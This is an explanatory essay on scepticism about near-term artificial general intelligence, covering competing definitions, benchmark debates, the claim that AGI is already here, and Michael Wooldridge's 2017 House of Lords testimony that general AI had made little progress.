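# Scepticism about near-term artificial general intelligence, and the claim that little progress has been made toward it

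## What the sceptics claim, and what "general" and "progress" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do, or learn to do, roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are openly trying to build it, and many people who work on it expect it soon. Many other researchers doubt this. Some dispute only the date, while others hold that recent advances in AI improved particular skills without bringing general intelligence any closer.

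Artificial general intelligence (AGI) contrasts with narrow AI, which is competent at one task or a small family of tasks. The standard examples of narrow AI are Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, each superhuman at one game and useless for anything else. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell (2024), who studies human and machine cognition at the Santa Fe Institute, describes the coinage as an attempt to recover AI's founding ambition after decades in which only narrow systems had worked.

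### The systems in dispute

Most of the present argument concerns large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM is a neural network, a program made of layers of simple units whose connections have adjustable strengths, or weights. Mitchell describes the training in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. The network receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. After "the kettle began to", "whistle" should get a high probability and "apologise" a very low one. A separate program then works out how each weight contributed to the error and adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more probable. Mathematically, training lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the actual next word. After enough training on web pages, books and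 video transcripts, the network writes fluently.

That alone does not make a usable assistant. Companies train the network further on conversations and instructions. They also pay people to choose the best of several answers, and use those choices as training data. Reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering, and rewards for success strengthen the behaviour that produced it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, points out that this works best where there is no dispute about what counts as a good answer, which may explain why reasoning models improved steeply in mathematics and coding. Sceptics emphasise this limitation because much intellectual work has no agreed standard for a good answer.

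An agent is a model that acts in steps. It takes an action, such as running code or opening a web page, and uses the result to choose the next one, until it reaches its goal. Agents make it harder to say what exactly is intelligent. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its tools, though they concede that this is like calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator.

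Researchers mostly measure generality and progress with benchmarks, which are sets of test items with a scoring rule. GSM-8K, for instance, contains over eight thousand school-level maths word problems, and FrontierMath contains hundreds of maths problems, up to research level. Benchmarks fail when test questions, or close copies, get into the training data (contamination), or when top scores climb so high that the test no longer distinguishes between models (saturation). Models also excel at some tasks but do poorly at others that people find no harder. Researchers call this jaggedness, and it makes a high score on one test a poor guide to performance on another.

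### Five claims under one name

Someone who is "sceptical about AGI" may be asserting any of the following:

- Today's systems are not AGI.
- Recent advances were not progress toward AGI.
- Current methods cannot reach AGI.
- AGI will not arrive soon.
- The term is too vague to use.

A person can accept the sceptics' claim about today's systems without accepting any of their other claims. In the *Superintelligent AI Debate* in the House of Lords in January 2026, Lord Tarassenko put general AI on the first of five levels and thought the next generation of models likely to reach the second. Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, was sceptical about the date but clearly believed in the progress. In *AGI Progress Report*, a letter from the early years of LLMs, he called the models of the time far from AGI and saw a year of "wildly exciting progress in what might be a 50- or 100-year journey".

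"Not soon" can also mean very different lengths of time. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, put AGI a decade away, and Marcus (2025), in *The last few months have been devastating*, counted this as a blow to the optimists. Not long before, most of the field would have thought a forecast of ten years recklessly early. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, gives slow and incremental progress as one reason for its forecast, which is a weaker claim than saying there has been no progress.

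The claim that current methods cannot produce AGI is separate from claims about timing and progress. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". Someone who agrees could still expect AGI within five years by another route. They could also think that LLMs will form part of the eventual machine, in which case building them was progress. The quoted claim also applies less widely than it once did, since developers now train models on images and by reinforcement learning as well as on text. Conversely, someone could think that current methods are sufficient but that AGI is far off because developers will run out of money to scale them up. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the growth in computing power behind recent gains probably cannot continue much past 2030, when a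 single cluster might cost a trillion dollars.

Even the no-progress claim can be true without the others, though in a slightly strained sense. If AGI arrived in 2023, as some people think, all advances since then have been improvements to AGI rather than progress toward it.

The claims are partly dependent on each other, though. Anyone who believes that current methods cannot produce AGI, or that AGI is far off, must also believe that today's systems fall short of it. But today's systems could fall short even if current methods can produce AGI soon. Much public argument misses this when a critic shows that a chatbot fails at something easy, which is evidence about whether it is AGI now, and then draws a conclusion about the next twenty years.

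Anyone who takes the complaint about vagueness strictly should neither assert nor deny the other four claims. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, come close to that position. They refuse to define the term, and they list eight things researchers have meant by "generality", including the variety of tasks a system performs, the variety of data it accepts, and success on data unlike its training data. Their worry is partly scientific. If nobody has settled what counts as a step toward AGI, no experiment can count against the claim that a given model is one, or against the claim that it isn't.

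Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more practical argument in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*. They argue that AGI would not mark a sharp change in AI's properties or its effects on the world, so if a company announced that it had built AGI, businesses and governments would have nothing to act on. Someone can accept this argument and still think that AI is improving very fast.

### What each definition would count as progress

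The oldest and most demanding definition of general AI is a machine with a mind. The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" to mean the thesis that a suitably programmed computer literally understands, and Michael Wooldridge of Oxford described general AI to the House of Lords in 2017 as conscious, self-aware machines that can converse. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, reject consciousness as a criterion because scientists have no agreed method of detecting it. If general AI requires a mind, test scores cannot show either progress toward it or a lack of progress.

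Most researchers who use the term mean competence across the cognitive tasks that people do, which is easier to measure. Morris and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that includes Legg, note that this definition doesn't specify which tasks or which people, and try to fill those gaps with two separate scales. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is how wide a range of tasks it does at that standard, and the team divides it only into narrow and general. A general system must cover a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

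| Level | Performance compared with people | Narrow systems at this level | General systems at this level, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, IBM's Watson | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
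| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

The overall rating is the level a system meets on most tasks. In 2023 the best LLMs were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, so their overall rating was Emerging. A model can therefore go from good to excellent at programming without raising its overall rating, while a less impressive improvement in factual accuracy might raise it a level.

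*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to the coarser of the two scales, "narrow or general", because it treats breadth as all or nothing. Their own scheme, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), has five grades of generality. The number of grades matters for the claim that little progress has been made, because a system that goes from one task to a thousand may still count as "narrow" on a two-grade scale, which would hide its growth in breadth.

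Burnell and colleagues, also from Google DeepMind, have since proposed a more detailed test. They divide cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, memory, reasoning and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). They would test a system on each faculty with private questions, then place it in the distribution of human scores. Their human sample would represent adults with at least an upper secondary education. That is an easier comparison than the skilled adults of the 2023 paper, and closer to the standard in *A Definition of AGI* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which is the versatility of a well-educated adult. The proposal is still mostly a plan. In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues judged existing benchmarks insufficient for this, with large gaps in learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

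Rival definitions put more weight on how readily a system learns something new than on what it can already do. Murray Shanahan, for example, described AGI as AI that is not specialised for particular tasks and can learn as broad a range of them as a human. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises François Chollet's argument that benchmarks measure skill, which a system can gain from enough training data without any general ability to reason. On this view, progress means needing less practice to master an unfamiliar task, and a higher score that comes from more practice does not count.

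OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues like that this definition doesn't depend on how a machine gets its results, but they point out that some things we associate with intelligence have no clear price, and that a capable system might earn nothing for legal or ethical reasons. They also place the definition high on their own scale, at the Exceptional level. Mitchell reads "most" as leaving out the plumbing and laundry-folding that robots still can't do. OpenAI seems less attached to the idea than it was, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes a new statement of principles that focuses more on present concerns.

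Several AI systems have earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but informed people who agree on the facts could still disagree about whether such a score brings AGI closer, because they define AGI differently. Someone who thinks AGI requires consciousness would see no evidence of progress in it. On the DeepMind scale, it is a gain in performance, but it raises the system's overall level only if mathematics was among the subjects holding the system back. Chollet would want to know how much similar mathematics the system had practised. Under OpenAI's charter, the score matters mainly as a hint about how well the system could do paid work, since solving olympiad problems is not itself a job.

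Mitchell makes the more basic objection that human intelligence is not general in the first place. In a radio interview, Science Friday's *'Artificial General Intelligence' Is Apparently Coming. What Is It?* (2025), she said that people have specific kinds of intelligence suited to their environments. In her article in *Science*, she writes that most cognitive scientists see intelligence as a mixture of general and specialised abilities, mostly adapted to an evolutionary niche, rather than as a quantity that can simply be increased. I do not think this invalidates the definitions that refer to human tasks, since "the range of things people can do" remains a meaningful target even if that range is narrow.

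 What it does undercut is the habit of treating "general" as a single property that a machine either has or lacks.

### The AI effect and its opposite

Scholars once predicted that a machine would need general, human-level intelligence to win at chess, translate between languages or hold a conversation. Machines now do all three, and each time many people concluded that the task had not required general intelligence after all. This habit is known as the AI effect, and enthusiasts call it moving the goalposts.

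Sceptics are sometimes right to reject a test of general intelligence after a machine has passed it. Chess seemed a good test because people who play it brilliantly can usually do much else, but Deep Blue could only play chess, which showed that the test was a bad one. Rejecting conversation as a test is harder to justify, because the models that learned to converse also learned to summarise, translate and write code, which is much closer to what the test was supposed to detect. A fair way to judge such a rejection is to check whether the system that passed the test can also do the other things that passing was meant to indicate.

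The opposite error is to treat every new skill as a step toward AGI. Ng recalls how IBM promoted Watson, which won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and how DeepMind wrote about AlphaGo a few years later. Both systems moved AI forward, but they also led some people to think the underlying technology was far more capable than it was.

Optimists also change what counts as AGI. Mitchell points out that the early ambition covered all human activities, and that definitions narrowed to "cognitive tasks" after robots proved hard to build. In January 2025 she predicted that people would try to redefine AGI so that they could say it exists. For example, R&D World reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker NVIDIA, declared AGI achieved, taking it to mean an agent able to create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building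 NVIDIA at zero.

### The view that AGI is already here

*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023) presents a more serious version of that position. It argues that the essential property of AGI is generality and that LLMs already had it. The models could handle almost any topic, many kinds of task, several media and dozens of languages. Above all, they could take on a new task from a description or a few examples in the prompt, with no further training, whereas earlier systems did only what their engineers had anticipated. The paper compares the LLMs of 2023 to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that was slow and unreliable but is still recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

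Morris and colleagues answered that breadth is not enough, because a model can attempt any piece of mathematics and still often get it wrong. They therefore rated the same systems as Emerging AGI. The two sides agreed fairly closely about what the models could do, but disagreed about how well a system must perform to count as AGI.

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks renewed the argument in *Nature* in February 2026, citing much stronger models. As Erika Johnson explains for the University of California, they argue that general intelligence cannot require perfection, mastery of every field or a human-like design, because no individual person has the first two and the third is an accident of biology. Instead, it requires breadth across domains and real depth within them. The first tier of evidence is ordinary conversation, the second is olympiad medals and PhD-level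 problems, and the third is revolutionary discoveries. They judged that frontier models had met the first two tiers, and that few humans meet the third.

To rate as Competent on the DeepMind scale, a system must match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and each task's comparison group includes only people who have the relevant skill. Hardly any single person would meet this standard if the tasks included law, programming and a few foreign languages.

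In the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Daniel Story criticised the article for dismissing the requirement that AGI have a body as anthropocentric. The article's own definition, AI that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, is already anthropocentric, and some human cognition involves movement and contact with the physical world.

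Tim Maudlin objected to inferring intelligence from behaviour. In principle, a look-up table with a stored reply for every possible conversation could pass any typed test, but nobody would call the table intelligent. So good output does not establish intelligence by itself, and what we know about how a system works is relevant evidence. The logic seems right, but it has little force against definitions like that of Morris and colleagues, who deliberately leave out the inner process and consider only what the system can do.

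Alfredo Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, takes the same idea further, arguing that LLMs generate text by statistical prediction and that this mechanism explains their behaviour without any appeal to intelligence. But knowing the training objective is far from knowing how a network solves a particular problem, and Bergen says that researchers lack a detailed account of how these abilities emerged. Vannacci's reasoning would also imply that a complete description of the brain's neurons would show that humans are not intelligent.

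Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give the reply with the most evidence behind it in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They say that AGI has historically meant flexible, reliable competence in unfamiliar situations, and that Chen and his co-authors substitute success on benchmarks. In one of their examples, people and LLMs rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The verdicts often matched, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident ratings even when the uncertainty was flagged in the input. Quattrociocchi and colleagues take this to show a difference in underlying process. Whether or not they are right, misplaced confidence is a fault in behaviour, so a better test can detect it or show that a later model no longer has it.

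Their treatment of mathematics has held up less well. They discounted AI proofs of isolated problems posed by Paul Erdős, describing the proofs as rapid search and recombination of known techniques and the problems as sometimes more obscure than deep. By June 2026 Mitchell, who does not favour the term AGI, was including long-standing mathematical problems among those AI had helped people solve.

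## Michael Wooldridge's statement that general AI had made no progress

Scepticism about progress is older than the chatbots that Chen and his critics debated. On 10 October 2017 Michael Wooldridge, who headed Oxford's computer science department and had worked on AI for 25 years, gave evidence to a House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, and Wendy Hall, a Southampton computer scientist who was co-chairing a review of AI for the government, gave evidence alongside him.

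In the transcript published by UK Parliament, general AI came up after Hall said that the new systems could learn from data. Viscount Ridley, a member of the committee, took this to mean that they "can learn anything", since nobody has to put the expertise in. He asked how this fitted with Wooldridge's written evidence, which he summarised as the view that there had "essentially been no progress in general AI".

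Wooldridge began by defining general AI as the Hollywood dream of conscious, self-aware machines that could hold a conversation like the one in the committee room. He called this a very nebulous goal. He then said, "possibly provocatively", that the field had not really made "any substantial progress" toward it, and added that this was a subject for the pub. He said the progress of the last decade was real and exciting, but all of it was in narrow AI, on tasks such as recognising faces, where programmers could supply large amounts of data showing right and wrong ways to do the job. He thought conscious machines were not impossible, but were not in sight. When Lord Giddens referred to his "assertion that there is no progress", Wooldridge answered that they needed to be clear about what he had meant by general AI.

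Wooldridge's statement is milder than Ridley's summary, because "no substantial progress" allows for some progress. He mentioned a decade as the period in which narrow AI advanced, but did not say how long general AI had gone without substantial progress. Another version of the claim gives the span as five years, but in this session he used that figure only for driverless cars. The figure also appears in the title of Mustoe's blog post about Wooldridge's ideas, *What has AI taught us over the last five years*, but Mustoe chose that period.

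His opinion was common. Hall told the same session that nobody had a system that mimics what our brains can do. In June 2016, Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher at Oxford, had told a House of Commons committee that general-purpose AI was "a very distant prospect". According to the UK Parliament transcript, Osborne went further than Wooldridge by attributing recent progress less to fundamental advances in algorithms than to finding narrow uses for existing techniques.

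### Giddens's question about meaning

Giddens, a sociologist, asked whether general AI was merely late or whether something in logic ruled it out. He had in mind John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese is alone in a room with a rulebook. The person receives notes in Chinese, looks up the shapes, and copies out the replies the rules prescribe. Readers outside believe they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but the person doesn't understand a word. A computer also handles symbols by their form (syntax), so Searle concluded that running a program cannot by itself give it a grasp of what the symbols mean (semantics). Giddens added that mastering meaning requires being an agent in the real world with a saturated knowledge of human society, and he could not see how AI would ever achieve this.

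Wooldridge said this was not a small question, and Bostrom answered it. Bostrom said that in older AI, the letter A could stand for "apple" and the computer could draw simple logical conclusions about A, but it could not recognise an apple. A neural network learns its representation of apples from many pictures. Engineers can then link that representation to a robot's movements, so that the robot also uses it to handle real apples.

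Bostrom's answer satisfies Giddens's requirement better than it rebuts Searle's argument. Searle had already considered a robot with cameras, and replied that the camera data would reach the person in the room as more symbols to look up. The models that later learned to converse did so mainly from text, without handling apples and at first without seeing any. So either a machine needs less contact with the world to talk sensibly than Giddens and Bostrom supposed, or these models talk sensibly without understanding what they say. Giddens could still hold the second view, but he could no longer expect a machine that lacks understanding to be unable to talk sensibly.

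Bostrom was closer to Wooldridge on the state of the technology. He said that machines had very limited ability to reason, use common sense or truly understand language, and that it was an open question how far the next decade would change this. He also warned that people who see a robot do one thing often wrongly assume it can do everything a human with that ability could do. Abilities that occur together in people may occur separately in machines. That warning is usually aimed at enthusiasts, but it applies equally to a critic who sees a machine fail at something easy and assumes it must be bad at everything harder.

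### What the committee made of it

The House of Lords committee published its report, *AI in the UK*, in April 2018. In a short passage on categories of AI, the committee concludes that "there has been little to no progress in the development of artificial general intelligence". It had received 223 written submissions and heard 57 witnesses, but it cites only Wooldridge's written evidence for this sentence.

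The committee had also changed the definition. Wooldridge told its members that he meant conscious machines, but the report defines AGI as a machine that can think, "or at least simulate convincingly", all the intellectual capacities of a human being. A machine could meet that standard without being conscious. The committee therefore applied a judgement about a very demanding goal to an easier one. Most experts in 2017 would probably have agreed with the committee's version too, but it is a different claim, and developments since then are much more directly relevant to it.

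The committee set general AI aside and used "artificial intelligence" in its report to mean narrow AI unless it stated otherwise. It judged many of the current hopes and fears about AI to be "out of kilter with reality". After discussing superintelligent machines and a world without work, it decided that the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". Most of its recommendations concern matters such as access to data, retraining, prejudice in automated decisions and the market power of large technology companies.

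Witnesses disagreed about who was to blame for the exaggeration. Many AI researchers blamed Hollywood and sensational reporting, and some feared a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops. Sarah O'Connor of the *Financial Times* said putting robots or AI in a headline guaranteed twice as many clicks. Others blamed the field. Kathleen Richardson and Nika Mahnič said scientists inflated AI's potential to win research grants, and the statistician David Spiegelhalter thought it was up to researchers to make sure the right stories appeared.

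The committee also discussed the "AI winters", periods when excitement gave way to disappointment and funding shrank. It expected interest and investment to persist this time because AI was already in commercial products, though it doubted that the excitement could last indefinitely. The committee was advising on the next few years of policy, so it was reasonable to concentrate on narrow AI. The sentence about AGI was less useful for the longer term, because one expert's view of the past decade is weak evidence about the next.

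### The advances of 2012 to 2017

Ridley's puzzle arises because he and Wooldridge were talking about different things. When Ridley said that the machines could learn anything, he was talking about the learning method, which is general if the same procedure works on many different tasks. Wooldridge was talking about the systems, and a system is general if one trained network can do many different tasks.

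The boom began with an advance in image recognition. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, trained on about 1.2 million labelled pictures, in a contest to label photographs with one of 1,000 categories. The correct label was missing from its best five guesses 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The network was narrow, because it could only choose among those categories. But researchers soon found that they could keep most of the trained network, which had learned to detect edges, textures and shapes, and replace only the last part. The modified network could learn another visual task, such as telling bird species apart, from far fewer examples. By Chollet's definition, which measures general intelligence by how little practice a new task requires, this was small but real progress, though only within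 vision.

DeepMind's work on Atari video games came closer to what Ridley had in mind. In 2015 its researchers described a program that received only the pixels on the screen and the score. It learned to estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After a move that earned reward *r* and led to a new situation *s′*, training adjusted the estimate toward

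*r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*),

which is the reward just received plus the value of the best next action *a′*. The factor γ, slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With the same design and settings for all 49 games, the method reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must do many things right before scoring at all, it got zero.

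The method was general, but DeepMind trained a new network from scratch for each game. A network that had mastered *Breakout* could not play *Pong*, and if it then learned *Pong* it would tend to forget *Breakout*, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In early 2017 another DeepMind team reduced this forgetting by protecting the connections that mattered most for earlier games. Their single network learned ten games in sequence, though it played them less well than ten separate networks would have.

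AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, was a still narrower system, since it played only Go. DeepMind had first trained it on records of human games. Eight days after Wooldridge gave evidence, DeepMind published a successor that learned Go from the rules and playing against itself. By December, DeepMind had also applied the same method to chess and shogi, again training a separate network for each game.

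Even this method only worked where the effects of each move were well specified. In a December 2018 VentureBeat interview, excerpted in Slashdot's *Artificial General Intelligence is Nowhere Close To Being a Reality*, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said that the way each move changes the position in a board game is easy to learn, whereas the real world is "much more tricky to figure out". Hassabis, whose company existed to build AGI, said there was "much further to go". A program can play millions of practice games because it knows exactly what each move will do, but nobody can give it such exact rules for a hospital ward or a negotiation.

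The transformer is the development hardest to reconcile with Wooldridge's claim. Eight researchers at Google published this neural network design in June 2017, four months before the Lords session. For each word in a passage, the network computes a query vector *q*, a key vector *k* and a value vector *v*. The weight that word *i* gives to word *j* is proportional to exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ/√*d*), where *d* is the length of the key vectors, and the network then represents word *i* by the weighted average of all the value vectors. This lets the network connect a pronoun such as "it" with the noun it refers to, however far back in the passage that noun is. The network can also process all the words of a training passage at once rather than one at a time, so developers could train much larger networks on much more text.

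The first transformers mostly translated from English into German or French, a task as narrow as recognising faces. But in the same month, seven of the eight inventors published *One Model To Learn Them All*, which describes a single network that they trained on eight tasks together, including labelling images, writing captions, recognising speech and translating. The network could do several quite different things, though not as well as the best specialised systems, and training on all the tasks together improved its results on those with little training data.

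Wooldridge was nearly right about the systems of the time. In October 2017 no single network did a wide range of things well, and the attempts to build one were early and mediocre. He was wrong if he meant that nothing from that decade would contribute to a more general machine, because transformers became the basis of the large language models that followed. Osborne's version looks worse in hindsight, because he played down the importance of fundamental advances in algorithms a year before one arrived. It would be unfair to blame either of them for not recognising it, since hardly anyone looking at a four-month-old translation program would have guessed what it would lead to.

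Expert opinion began to shift within a few years. AI100, a Stanford project in which a panel of experts periodically assesses the field, reported in 2021 that machine learning was still far from fully general AI, but that the last few years had brought "important progress" toward making systems more general. The panel considered one family of techniques, which learns a skill by writing a small program for it, narrow because each use needed a lot of human engineering and the resulting programs did not generalise easily. The Atari method needed little engineering for each new game, so the first of these reasons does not apply to it.

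### Conversation, self-awareness and consciousness

Wooldridge's claim can also be checked against his own definition of general AI. He said such a system would, among other things, converse, and machines now do. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had people chat by text with a human and a machine simultaneously for five minutes, then decide which was which. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a particular persona, people took it for the human 73% of the time. A five-minute chat is less demanding than a committee hearing, but current models can also discuss AI policy at length and answer follow-up questions.

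The Lords report opens with an imagined day in a world full of AI, in which someone phones the bank and only gradually realises that "Sarah", who is arranging a replacement card, is software. The House of Lords committee described every application in the story as already in use or about to become available. Narrow AI could handle a call about a bank card because such a call follows a predictable course. Wooldridge, however, was talking about conversation that can go anywhere, like the one he was having, and no machine was close to that in 2017.

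A defender of his claim could say that conversation was only meant as a sign of a conscious mind, so a machine that converses without one is not progress. This position is consistent, but it is an instance of the AI effect, and it makes conversation irrelevant to whether general AI is getting closer. Wooldridge gave no hint of this when he included conversation in his definition.

Self-awareness is harder to judge because the word has two meanings. In the modest sense, a self-aware system keeps track of its own knowledge and limits, which researchers can test. Anthropic researchers found in 2022 that large language models could estimate fairly well how likely their own answers were to be correct. But Quattrociocchi and his co-authors describe overconfident ratings of news sources, which show that this ability is unreliable. In the other sense, a self-aware system has an inner life and knows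 it, which involves consciousness.

Without an agreed test for consciousness, "no progress" is as hard to establish as "progress". Wooldridge was surely right that nobody knew how to build a conscious machine. But to judge how far the field had come, he needed some idea of how far it had to go, and he had just called the goal nebulous. He did acknowledge that researchers were beginning to have better ideas about the brain, which suggests he was judging progress partly by scientific understanding rather than by what machines could do. By that measure, an excellent chatbot that nobody can explain might not count for much.

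### His confidence about driverless cars

In the same session Wooldridge was much more optimistic about driverless cars, which he regarded as a narrow task. He said that he was "more bullish" about them than Bostrom because "the technology is solved", and that it only had to be introduced and the large social and legal issues dealt with. He thought it entirely plausible that driverless vehicles would be on British motorways within five years. He predicted that they would be normal within twenty years, and that within fifty our grandchildren would laugh at the idea that we used to drive ourselves.

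Driverless cars were not on British motorways by October 2022. Wooldridge had called this plausible rather than certain, so his prediction was not clearly wrong, but the technology was clearly not solved in 2017. By 2020 he was more careful. He told ACM, the computing society, that he expected level 4 autonomy relatively soon but that level 5 was a much bigger challenge. A level 4 car drives itself without human help within set limits, such as a mapped part of a city, while a level 5 car can drive anywhere a person could. He was right about level 4. In October 2020 Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona.

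Handling the last few per cent of driving situations, such as burst water mains, police officers waving cars through red lights and children in fancy dress, may take some of the broad understanding that Wooldridge thought was nowhere in sight. Driving looked narrow because it is one job and companies could collect huge amounts of data on it. His two judgements erred in opposite directions, since he thought driving was finished when it wasn't, and he put open-ended conversation in the same distant category as conscious machines about five years before the release of ChatGPT.

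### What he has conceded and what he maintains

The Lords invited Wooldridge back on 14 October 2020 to see how things had turned out. In the transcript, the House of Lords' *Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he says he would underline the 2017 predictions "as still being my predictions". He was answering a question about opportunities and risks over the next five years, and he went on to talk about healthcare, so he was not directly reaffirming his view of general AI. In 2017 he had imagined phones and watches that could warn people of dementia or heart disease long before they had symptoms. He still thought healthcare the most exciting opportunity, but said moving a technique from the laboratory into hospitals was slow.

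He named the abuse of personal data as the greatest risk, followed by complacency about what AI can do. When a program that diagnoses cancer seems to be doing the right thing, people conclude that it must be very good, he said, but "this technology is really brittle". A brittle system works well on familiar cases and can fail badly on slightly different ones. He gave the same warning about a system in Durham that advised on whether to keep people in police cells overnight, and said AI's advice should be one more opinion to consider rather than a replacement for human judgement. He also doubted that any radiologist had lost a job to AI, despite Hinton's forecast. He was more pessimistic about call centres, where he said the only part of some jobs that takes human intelligence is understanding the caller, and the rest is largely following a script.

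Nobody in that session mentioned large language models, although OpenAI had released GPT-3 about four months earlier. By late 2023 Wooldridge had made what amounts to his biggest concession. *With the rise of LLMs, what should we really be concerned about* reports that, before one of his Royal Institution Christmas Lectures, he described these models as "weird things beamed down to Earth" that had suddenly made possible things in AI that were "just philosophical debate until three years ago". Three years earlier, in 2020, he had stood by his predictions. His Big Think profile describes LLMs as an impressive advance that still leaves us far from human-level capabilities.

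Wooldridge remains sceptical of runaway superintelligence. In one version of the idea, a machine as intelligent as a person could improve itself, and the improved machine could do so again, until people lost control of the process. *Transcript for Interview with Michael Wooldridge* (Bi, 2025) quotes him calling this "deeply implausible". He complains that the story crowds out discussion of more immediate risks, and he thinks it appeals to people for much the same reason as *Frankenstein*, in which a creation turns on its maker. That may explain the story's popularity, but it is not evidence about what machines will be able to do. His argument also doesn't settle whether there has been progress toward general AI, because AI could become steadily more general without suddenly escaping human control.

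Wooldridge's view of AGI has changed less than his view of language models. Just after the 2017 session, he wrote in *Mike Wooldridge speaks on AI at The House of Lords* that conscious machines were not imminent and that he saw "no path taking us there". In May 2026 he told *The Guardian* much the same about AGI. According to *Oxfordprofessorn*, a summary in the Swedish business paper *Realtid*, he sees no clear path to AGI and thinks companies use the term to create drama and attract investors. He remains enthusiastic about AI that improves diagnosis, energy systems and logistics.

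The claim that there is no visible path to AGI is easier to defend than the claim that there has been no progress. But in October 2017, Wooldridge could not see a route to a machine that converses freely, even though the transformer had been published four months earlier. When models that could do this arrived, he compared them to something from outer space. His field surprised him despite his expertise, so his failure to see a path to AGI in 2026 is only modest evidence that none exists.

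In 2026, Wooldridge argues more concretely that the models lack a basic understanding of the world. He likes to say that they cannot even find the kitchen in an unfamiliar house. Mustoe attributes to him the related idea that human understanding comes from billions of years of evolution in the natural world, which no amount of text can replace. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak once proposed a test for machine intelligence similar to the kitchen example, in which a machine has to walk into a strange house and make a cup of coffee.

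The example is a little unfair as a criticism of a chatbot, since a program without a body cannot find a kitchen, and it is too strong as a claim about AI in general. In 2023 Theophile Gervet and colleagues sent robots to find objects such as a bed or a toilet in six unfamiliar homes, and the best approach succeeded 90% of the time. However, it was a specialised navigation system that could do very little else. Wooldridge can still fairly ask for a single machine that finds the kitchen, makes the coffee and then talks sensibly about the House of Lords.

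## Arguments from theory that task skill does not add up to general intelligence

Wooldridge's claim that he sees no path to AGI is about what his field knows. Other sceptics have tried to show something stronger, that the current approach to AI research does not lead to AGI however far researchers pursue it. If they are right, a new success in mathematics or programming is no evidence of how close AGI is. Their arguments draw on philosophy, probability, computational complexity and the way companies train and release models, and they face quite different difficulties.

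### The first-step fallacy

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, spent decades criticising AI researchers for treating each new program as a step toward a thinking machine. He called this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, and Mitchell (2021) revives it in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. The fallacy is to assume that AI research has been moving along a continuum from the start, so that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress". Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. Mitchell finds the same assumption in what people said about Deep Blue, Watson and GPT-3.

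Neither Dreyfus nor Mitchell sets the argument out in steps, but it needs premises something like these:

1. A success at one task brings general intelligence closer only if whatever produced the success is also something that general intelligence requires.
2. Narrow systems succeed by exploiting features of their own task, such as the fixed rules of chess.
3. General intelligence requires common sense, the mass of mostly unconscious knowledge that people bring to any situation, and the methods behind narrow successes do not supply it.

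It follows that narrow successes, however many there are, do not bring general intelligence closer.

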